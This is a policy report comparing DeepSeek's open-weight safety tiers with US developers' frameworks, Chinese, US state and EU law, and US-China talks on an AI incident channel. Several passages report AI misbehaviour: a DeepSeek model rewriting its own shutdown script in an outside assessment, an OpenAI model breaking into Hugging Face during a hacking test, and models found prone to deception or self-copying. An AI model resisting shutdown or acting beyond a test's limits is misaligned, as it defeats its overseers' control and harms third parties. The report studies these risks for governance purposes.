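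An L1 model is by definition weaker than the best open model, so releasing one can't raise the best ability available in open models. Only an L2 or L3 release can, and both need a red-line analysis. If every developer followed DeepSeek's policy and judged the red lines correctly, open models could advance as far as the red lines but no further, however often the tiers moved. The policy is weaker because not all of DeepSeek's rivals have adopted it. Suppose the red line is at 78. If a less careful rival publishes a model at 85, DeepSeek's model at 82 becomes L1 and no longer needs the analysis that would have stopped its release. DeepSeek's general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk would still apply, but that promise is much easier to interpret generously.

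A recent example of this problem is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which narrowly beat Daybreak Blue on the Artificial Analysis hacking test. DeepSeek's rules would rate a model with that result L3 in hacking, assuming no closed model did better. Moonshot published the weights anyway. If DeepSeek used the same test, it could now publish any model that scores slightly below K3.1 Pro without analysing the red line for hacking.

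Under the policy, DeepSeek therefore has to do little while it is behind and much more if it takes the lead. In August and September it released models that did worse than the best Chinese open-weight model on overall indexes, and similar models would probably be L1 in most areas. A DeepSeek model that led the world in hacking would always be L3 in that area. Liang promised that the company's strongest model would be open, and the policy repeats DeepSeek's commitment to open weights. The policy also states when DeepSeek would break that promise, but those conditions have not yet arisen.

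### US policies and the exceptions for rivals

The main US policies list abilities that would be dangerous regardless of which developer reached them first. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for abilities in biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, so when OpenAI had doubts about Astra in August, it had to consider the model's development as well as its launch date. A better model from Google or DeepSeek would not have moved Astra to a lower level.

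Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* works similarly, using what it calls critical capability levels. In September 2025 Google added one for harmful manipulation, a risk DeepSeek also covers. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework five months earlier. On this risk, Google is therefore closer to DeepSeek than to OpenAI.

The closest American precedent for DeepSeek's approach came from Meta, when it still published the weights of its best models. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, given what people could already do with other tools. A developer that intends to publish weights has a practical reason to use this test, since it can't add safeguards later and needs some way to decide which releases would add to the existing risk.

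But the US policies also depend partly on what rivals do. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High-level model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Google was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its framework, warning that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

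Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Later versions kept this approach but allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitment to stop with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new policy also adds regular public reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

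Such exceptions are easy to defend for any single company. If a rival has already released a dangerous model without safeguards, a careful company that loses its customers to that rival hasn't made anyone safer. But when several companies reserve the right to follow the least careful one, that company in effect decides for all of them. The exceptions also give each company a reason to look for evidence that another has gone first.

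DeepSeek's tiers and OpenAI's exception could lead both companies to loosen their safety requirements. Suppose OpenAI's High level for hacking starts at 80, its best model scores 90 and has strong safeguards, and DeepSeek has a model at 85, which is L2. If DeepSeek finds that its model stays below the red line and publishes it, anyone can run a High-level model without filters, and OpenAI can consider lowering its requirements. If OpenAI does so, and lighter safeguards let it release a model at 100 sooner, the L3 boundary moves to 100. DeepSeek's next model, at 95, is then still only L2.

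Each company could follow its own policy exactly at every step. The process would stop when DeepSeek reached a red line, or when OpenAI concluded that a further change would increase the overall risk. In both cases, the company that wants to release the model makes the judgement. OpenAI's policy is better for the public in one respect, because OpenAI has to announce an adjustment, whereas the rules for a DeepSeek model change when it drops to a lower tier, without anyone having to announce a decision.

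There is no good evidence yet that a Chinese release has led a US developer to use its exception, and OpenAI slowed Astra soon after K3 came out.

### What developers have done in practice

The text of a developer's safety policy is weak evidence of how safe its models are, because a developer can follow a weak policy carefully or ignore a strong one. Anthropic postponed a training run this autumn, nine months after dropping its formal commitment to stop. OpenAI has had detailed rules on hacking for years, but its model broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability.

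DeepSeek's testing is hard to judge because the company has published so little about it. The documentation for V3.2 did not mention safety tests. Earlier, in September 2025, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao) relayed a South China Morning Post report that the company had quietly assessed the dangers of its models to public safety and social stability. DeepSeek released no results, and the report gave neither the date nor the scope of the assessment. Experts attributed such secrecy to Beijing's caution about AI risks, which leads companies to keep what they know confidential. If they are right, the lack of published tests for V3.2 is weak evidence that DeepSeek did none, but the quality of any tests it did run remains unknown.

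That secrecy eased in November 2026, when Concordia AI published an assessment of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the company's filters and 12% of the time with them. Anyone who downloads the weights runs the model without those filters, so results like these explain why DeepSeek now wants separate approval for weights.

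DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, according to Zhidongxi. Concordia AI isn't a complete outsider, since it also helped write the red lines that DeepSeek now uses. Still, a developer that only wanted praise would have had little reason to let this result be published. The bigger problem is that Concordia AI published its report on 25 November, 104 days after DeepSeek posted V4-Pro's weights. DeepSeek may have seen some of the findings earlier, but users who downloaded the model in August couldn't have. Under the new policy, the tests must come before the release, and the model card (the document that describes a model to its users) must summarise the results and the reasons for publishing the model.

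The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models from several companies and countries against the same framework. Its technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorted models into green, yellow and red zones, with yellow as an early warning. No model reached a red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models in biology and chemistry. Some reasoning models were also in the yellow zone for deception or for copying themselves. The results are far too old to be much of a guide to K3.1 Pro or GPT-6 Astra. But the testing shows that a Chinese institution can apply one set of limits to both Chinese and US models, and any shared norm would need someone to do that.

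Moonshot is the clearest example of a Chinese developer accepting a lower score for the sake of safety. It removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain it would otherwise have made. The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%.

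Removing data is useful for an open-weight developer because users can't switch this safeguard off as they can a filter. DeepSeek's policy favours this kind of measure. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced steps to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models. Three large Chinese developers have thus said they will weaken a model in one area before publishing it, which suggests that they won't release everything they can build.

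Moonshot's result also shows that this kind of removal may achieve little. Most of K3.1 Pro's improvement over its predecessor survived. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, so a model trained to find and fix software faults learns much of what an attacker needs even if it never sees an attack. Somebody with the weights could train the model on the missing material, much of which is presumably public, and might recover the 9.5 points at modest cost. Moonshot gave up little that its customers wanted, since few businesses choose an office agent for its ability to break into computers, and a lower hacking score may even reassure them. Removing general programming data would probably have reduced the risk more, but it would have been a much greater sacrifice.

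Comparisons of developers across all these practices have so far favoured US companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has experts grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. DeepSeek and Zhipu got a D, up from an F in July, and Alibaba got a D−. xAI and Meta, also US companies, were close to the Chinese companies, so the largest gap was between the three leading US developers and everyone else.

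The index depends heavily on what companies publish, which puts a developer that tests in private at a disadvantage. The institute warned in its July 2025 edition that voluntary disclosure and self-governance are less common among Chinese companies, partly because the state already regulates them. Those editions also came before DeepSeek's policy and Concordia AI's assessment. If DeepSeek ran the same tests but documented them better, its grade could rise without its models becoming any safer. The grades still matter, since a shared norm would need disclosure too, but a secretive company and a careless one may need different remedies even if both receive a D.

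### What outsiders can check

Anyone with enough computers can run K3.1 Pro without Moonshot's filters, use new questions and publish the result without the company's permission. With 200 tasks, a measured score of 81% has a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 200) ≈ 0.054,

or 5.4 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell 81% from 90.5%, provided that the tasks are comparable to Moonshot's. Researchers could go further and measure how much extra training it takes to restore the lost hacking ability. But they can't confirm that removing the data caused the difference, because Moonshot hasn't published the version that scored 90.5%.

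Customers can test a closed model only through the access its developer allows. When Claude or GPT refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model's own training or from a separate filter, and customers often can't tell which. Testers need the developer's cooperation to find out what someone who stole the weights could do with the underlying model. OpenAI and Anthropic have given government testers in the US and Britain early access to some models, but the developers decide what outside testers can see and what they can publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's report.

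| What an outsider may want to know | Open-weight developer | Closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| What the released model can do without filters | Anyone can test it | Only testers whom the developer invites |
| Whether the filters on the hosted service work | Any customer can test them | Any customer can test them |
| What the developer removed from the training data | Outsiders rely on its word | Outsiders rely on its word |
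| What its unreleased models can do | Only testers whom the developer invites | Only testers whom the developer invites |

Training data are a weak point on both sides. DeepSeek promises to filter its data for safety before training, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave it zero for explaining how it acquires data. DeepSeek had said that it trained V3's base model on web pages and e-books, without synthetic data, and that it also licenses data from other companies, but this was too general to earn a point. Without more detail, nobody outside the company can tell whether DeepSeek has removed instructions for making a weapon or never collected them.

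Outsiders could also check some of DeepSeek's tier decisions by running a new model and the best existing open-weight model on the same hacking tests, to see whether an "L1" model was the weaker of the two. The result would depend on which tests they chose, and DeepSeek could fairly reply that it had used others. DeepSeek could avoid this dispute by naming its tests and reference models on the model card before releasing the weights. Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether an L3 model had a sufficient safety margin, because the analysis stays inside the company and depends more on experts' judgement than on any single score.

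It's hardest to verify that a developer has held something back. When DeepSeek publishes an L3 model, people can examine the model and argue about the decision. If the committee blocks one, the public may see only a longer gap between releases. OpenAI's announcements about Astra showed that a company can disclose such a decision without publishing the model. A short notice naming the risk area and the tier would give outsiders something to check and show DeepSeek's rivals that it had given something up to follow its own rules.

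## National rules and international agreements that apply now

DeepSeek could take its safety policy offline within a day because no Chinese law required it to publish one. Neither China nor the US requires developers to show that a frontier model is safe from catastrophic misuse before they publish its weights. Chinese regulators check public chatbots before launch, mostly for forbidden content. California requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. The Chinese and US governments have agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but have not published how either works.

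### What Chinese law requires

China's main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the public in mainland China a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. Registration is still routine, and Shanghai announced two more registered services on 23 September 2026, according to Yicai. A company that finds illegal output after launch must stop it, correct the model and tell the regulator.

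A technical document from 2024, now a national standard, describes the assessment. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The test banks cover 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

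These pass marks make sense for harms that grow with the number of bad answers, but they are much too low for catastrophic risks, where one answer may be enough. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous questions and its failures are independent, someone who asks 20 different ones has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one answer. The 2024 document tells companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

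The Measures also cover services, not models. They exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. DeepSeek therefore has to register its chatbot, but the Measures have no rule about posting model weights on a foreign site such as Hugging Face, and they do not cover a model that DeepSeek uses only for its own research.

The AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to covering the risks in DeepSeek's policy. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The revised version covers loss of control, the misuse of knowledge about weapons, and faults that spread from open models to products built on them. But the framework is only guidance, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving the monitoring of AI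 risks but gives developers no specific duties.

### Why Beijing has not restricted open weights

As of August 2026, Beijing had not barred any open-weight release, although it has the power to do so. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech in Shanghai in July, and some observers took this as a final decision in its favor. But Xi's next point was about security and controllability, and he ended by asking for better measures against "loss of control", which in Chinese official usage covers more than an AI system escaping its operators.

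Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because anyone trying to reach many people in China would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance. A cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help design a pathogen seems more likely to change it. Even then, officials could order developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning open weights. Chinese experts told Webster they expect US developers to encounter the worst surprises first, which would give Beijing time to block a release.

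Beijing already had one such warning in July, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, though it first removed cyberattack material from the training data. The incident also gave supporters of open models an argument. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that closed US models had refused to help his team fight off the attack, so the team used an open Chinese one (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

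### US federal policy and the state laws

The US government has no equivalent of China's registration system. A 2023 order by Joe Biden required developers to report training runs above 10^26 calculations and share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. CAISI still tests some models before release, but only when the developer agrees. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026 he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", which suggests that he would rather prosecute harm than set rules in advance.

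The US government can still act abruptly. In June it used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for almost three weeks. But no general law specifies in advance which abilities will lead to such action, so developers have difficulty planning for it.

The states have gone further. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's. The table lists these state laws alongside the Chinese Measures and the EU's AI Act.

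| Law | Who has to comply | Before or at release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public services in mainland China | Security assessment and registration | Stop illegal output, correct the model, report it |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 calculations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Report critical incidents within 15 days |
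| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework | Report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 calculations | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Report serious incidents |

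None of the three state laws requires official approval before a model is released. A developer that publishes its framework, follows it and describes its tests may release any model the framework allows. The laws therefore make it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly, as DeepSeek could, but they let the company decide what to promise. Only the Illinois law adds an outside check, in the form of audits, and the first of these are more than a year away.

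The fines are also small. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation in New York and for each violation in California. OpenAI earned $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every 20 minutes. Delaying a flagship model by a day would cost a developer more than such a fine, so the laws work mainly through publicity and California's whistleblower protections.

California regulates the internal use of models in one respect, by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use. This may turn out to be the law's most useful provision, because OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly keep their strongest models for their own staff. Chinese law has no comparable requirement.

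### Which developers foreign laws reach

Nothing in California's definition of a frontier developer depends on nationality, but the thresholds probably exclude most Chinese companies. Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens to train Qwen3. If it used as many for Qwen4-Max, with 71 billion active parameters and six calculations per parameter for each token, the main training run took

6 × 71 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 calculations.

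That is well below California's threshold of 10^26. Compute used for reinforcement learning also counts, but it would have to be more than five times that of the main run to reach the threshold. Moonshot's revenue, about $300 million a year in June, would also keep it out of the group with the heaviest duties. A compute threshold therefore favours developers that get strong results from few chips, which Chinese companies have learned to do because of the chip shortage.

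The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so on the same assumptions Qwen4-Max would be above it. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. Publishing the weights exempts a developer from some paperwork but not from the duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. If OpenAI's revenue continued at its second-quarter rate, its maximum fine would be about $800 million. An amendment in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, but not its rules for general-purpose models.

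In practice the EU has more influence over US developers than Chinese ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025, though a company can comply without signing. The Commission can fine a company with European customers and offices, but it has little power over one that only publishes model weights online. Chinese rules cover foreign chatbots offered to the public in China, but they have little effect on OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't sell there.

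### The risks these laws leave out

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The definition doesn't include mass manipulation, although both DeepSeek and Google test for it. It also doesn't cover damage that accumulates across incidents, so a thousand attacks that each did $2 million of damage wouldn't count, despite totaling $2 billion.

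China's binding rules have almost the opposite gap. They closely regulate what models tell the public but leave weapons, autonomous hacking and loss of control to voluntary guidance. A company that obeyed both sets of rules would have considered most of the major risks, but few companies have to obey both. The EU's code comes closest to covering all the major risks.

### Earlier voluntary commitments

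China and the US have signed one broad statement on AI safety together. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, they joined 26 other countries and the EU in declaring that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The signatories promised to cooperate in identifying risks, which led to an international scientific report on AI safety, with a Chinese expert on its panel. But China did not join the governments that agreed at the same summit to test models with their developers before release.

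Companies made more specific promises in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Zhipu, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those levels. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted 12 companies with published policies, all of them signatories, but Zhipu was not among them. Anthropic, one of the 12, dropped its version of the promise not to develop or deploy such models in February 2026.

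In December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance organised a similar pledge. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and be more open about their systems. But the pledge set no level of risk at which a company would stop, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the companies are keeping it. DeepSeek did not publish its own red lines until December 2026, two years after signing, but its policy is now more detailed than the Seoul commitments would have required.

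### From the Beijing summit to the New York talks

In 2026 the two governments moved from general statements to regular talks. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) records an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compared this with the Chinese account and found that the two governments meant different things by the phrase. Washington emphasised deals, and Beijing a doctrine for the whole relationship.

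The summit produced an intention to hold talks on AI. Fudan University (2026) credited it with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* expressed less confidence in what the new channels would achieve. Asia Times cited a Reuters report of 21 July that the governments were planning an official AI dialogue. On 17 July, China had launched its own international AI organisation with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race.

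The dialogue began in New York in September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to CCTV's report on a commerce ministry briefing. The ministry called it the first dialogue on AI. It was the first within the trade talks, but US and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. Bessent said the US had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

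The choice of negotiators may matter as much as the proposal. Bessent and He can settle a tariff dispute, but neither runs an agency that tests models or responds to cyberattacks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry also said follow-up would stay within the trade talks. This gives AI a regular place on the agenda of two powerful officials, but it also ties the dialogue to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. A new tariff war could end both.

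### The September agreement in two versions

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, and their governments published the results two days later. The American text is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its wording on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text is Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

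| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel "for SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

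The two texts match closely. This is good evidence that officials negotiated the wording and that both governments accept it. The difference in names is mostly a matter of taste. Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and his administration uses SI for AI in general. The White House claimed that both countries had agreed to use the new term, but Xinhua didn't adopt it. If anyone later took "SI incidents" to mean only incidents with systems far beyond human ability, there would be no incidents for the channel to handle for now.

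Both texts contain promises to communicate, and neither limits what a developer may build or release. Trump seemed happy with that, writing on the morning of the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Two days before the summit, he had told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But according to Xinhua, Xi used the talks to call for joint efforts against misuse and for continued human control, and Trump agreed that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more on AI.

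These positions are compatible if Trump objects to international regulation of companies but not to talks between governments. Roytburg sees a gap between the administration's public stance and its private diplomacy. In any case, the September agreement did not require either leader to impose domestic rules.

The Chinese foreign ministry's statement also included a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but the two governments might need both if an AI incident looked like an attack.

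### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). An exchange of testing methods would have been the first part of the dialogue to deal directly with what developers do.

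Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, three days after the US tightened its chip rules. Accounts of what they agreed on AI differ by source.

| Statement about AI | Who made it | In the Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| The countries should coordinate against AI safety risks | Xi | Yes |
| AI must always stay under human control | Xi | Yes |
| The countries should cooperate more on superintelligence | Trump, as Xinhua paraphrased him | Yes |
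| There should be at least minimum guardrails | Trump, to NBC | No |
| Humans should be involved in military decisions | Bessent, to CNBC | No |

Xinhua's readout presents each of the first three as one leader's view, not a joint decision. According to the readout, the leaders agreed to produce only an action plan for the relationship as a whole, which may or may not cover AI. The readout doesn't mention the incident channel.

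BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both thought some minimum guardrails would be good, but had not discussed what that meant. On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. Developers cannot comply with an undefined minimum that one leader mentioned in an interview. It may still give negotiators an opening, since Trump has now said publicly that he doesn't object to every shared limit.

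Bessent's claim is more specific. He told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first rule would prevent a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the second would allow it if a person had ordered the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

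Biden and Xi made a firmer agreement in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. The new understanding would cover far more weapons, but the evidence for it is much weaker. It also doesn't affect commercial developers unless they sell to the armed forces. Bessent treated it as separate from competition, adding that US companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

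### The November session and the G20

Neither government appears to have announced that the AI dialogue held its planned November session, though officials may have met privately. The Korea Times suggested that the promised exchange might simply be the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case both governments kept to their timetable. But there is no public sign of the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected. China's commerce ministry did announce that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, as Ng reports, so officials were evidently willing to publicise working-level talks.

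Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce are the main unfinished business, according to AsiaOne. The leaders could use the summit to explain the channel or the guardrails, but neither has publicly promised to do so. The summit may matter for AI mainly because extending the truce would allow the talks that include the AI dialogue to continue.

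### What the incident channel still lacks

The channel is the most practical result of the year's diplomacy, but also the least explained. Some officials and commentators compare it to the Cold War "red telephone". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent has since said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

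The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the trigger is hard to define. A US model attacked a company with users all over the world, including Chinese developers that publish their model weights there, but the attack caused no deaths and no reported lasting damage. Counting such incidents as serious could mean frequent alerts on the channel, while excluding them may mean the first alert comes only after a disaster.

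The US government would also have to learn of an incident before it could warn China. OpenAI took about a week to discover the break-in. The table adds the legal reporting deadlines to that week, assuming all the rules had applied at the time.

| Rule | Deadline once the developer knows | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | 10 |
| EU code of practice, for serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | 12 |
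| California | 15 days | 22 |

These reports would go to New York, the EU and California, and none of those governments runs the channel. The incident might not have qualified for reporting in California, where a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without anyone being hurt, but only if this shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. China sets faster reporting deadlines, of one to four hours for serious cybersecurity incidents, but it designed them for companies whose own networks are under attack. A developer whose model attacks someone else might not think they apply.

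A hotline depends on adequate staffing. The line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 had operators and translators on duty day and night, and they sent test messages every hour. If the AI channel runs through the trade negotiators' offices, a fast-moving incident at the weekend might get no response until Monday. A hotline also needs someone willing to answer. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

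Sending an alert could also harm the sender, because a rival would learn what the sender's most advanced model can do and how its safeguards failed. The receiving government could use the warning to protect its own systems or to look for the same weakness in the sender's. Without an agreement on confidentiality, each side has a reason to delay a warning until the other is likely to find out anyway, when the warning would be much less useful.

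The channel would also work differently for open and closed models. OpenAI might notice an attack by someone using GPT and report it. If criminals in a third country run Kimi on their own computers, Moonshot may never know, and Beijing would have nothing to report. A duty to warn about one's own models would therefore fall mostly on the US, and there would often be no warning about open models, which are the hardest to recall.

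## Which further safety commitments could cover both countries

The two governments have agreed only to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents, and people who want more disagree about where to start. Some would secure the US lead first and treat agreements as an extra. Others would cooperate on the few dangers both governments already fear, or have both countries limit development itself. These positions overlap. Amodei, for example, wants both coordination with China and strict export controls.

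### Keeping the US lead

*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the security argument for staying ahead. It assesses models from seven Chinese developers and concludes that the greatest risks come from the Communist Party, which can use these models for censorship, espionage and military power. Cheap open-weight models also make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. A safety agreement would do little about these risks, because they would remain even if every model worked as its developer intended.

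CNAS mostly recommends watching China more closely. It wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release. It also wants a classified programme to probe Chinese models for weaknesses. Others argue for withholding chips from China. Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, told a Senate committee in June that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

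The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that the US has about ten times as much compute as China can access, and that this gives US models a lead of about eight months. Stricter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise the ratio to well over 100. If a tenfold advantage gives an eight-month lead, another factor of ten should add about eight more months (the institute says "several"). Stopping distillation might add seven, for a total of 23 months, close to the institute's best case of just over two years. However, the seven-month estimate comes from US industry, which has an interest in a high figure.

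A lead of that length would let US developers spend a year on safety work and still be ahead. But Beijing argues that chip controls destroy the trust an agreement would need. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, blamed unilateral export controls and exclusive groups of countries for holding up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the US obtained an overwhelming advantage. One possible reaction is to steal model weights. The Institute for Progress concedes that stolen weights could quickly erase the lead, and that AI companies can't yet protect their weights from a capable state.

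Supporters of the controls can reply that relaxing them has achieved little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China helped Chinese developers in the short term but did not appear to change the country's push to make its own chips. Xi also asked for cooperation on AI safety three days after Washington tightened its rules in November, so the controls evidently don't end the talks.

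That reply leaves two problems. This policy doesn't require US developers to use their lead for safety, so they could use it to go faster. A lead also gives limited protection, because a Chinese system that can run a cyberattack on its own is dangerous even if a US system is better. For this reason, CNAS wants officials to judge Chinese models by what they can do, and the danger does justify testing them.

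### Cooperating on shared dangers

China and the United States can compete to build AI and still both want to know when a model has escaped its developer's control. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that by September 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot had all acted outside the intended limits of a test. Moonshot, which developed the Kimi K3 model involved, is a Chinese company, so the problem is no longer only American. The fund expected little from the Washington summit but thought that talks could prepare the way for more serious coordination. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise want the two governments to start talking regularly before they face an emergency.

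Official Chinese texts support this kind of cooperation more clearly than any other kind. *Qiushi* reported that attackers used AI in 2026 to break into water and power systems in several cities, and that investigators traced the attacks to several countries. It also complained that countries have no common standard for reporting software flaws, so flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries before the companies could limit the damage. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website blamed the accident on America's market-led approach to AI, called for early warning and emergency response systems, and urged leading developers to be prudent.

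The two governments weigh AI risks differently. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. If so, attacks on power grids would be a better subject for a first shared commitment than loss of control. The Center for American Progress would go further and use the dialogue to discuss moderating the speed of AI development.

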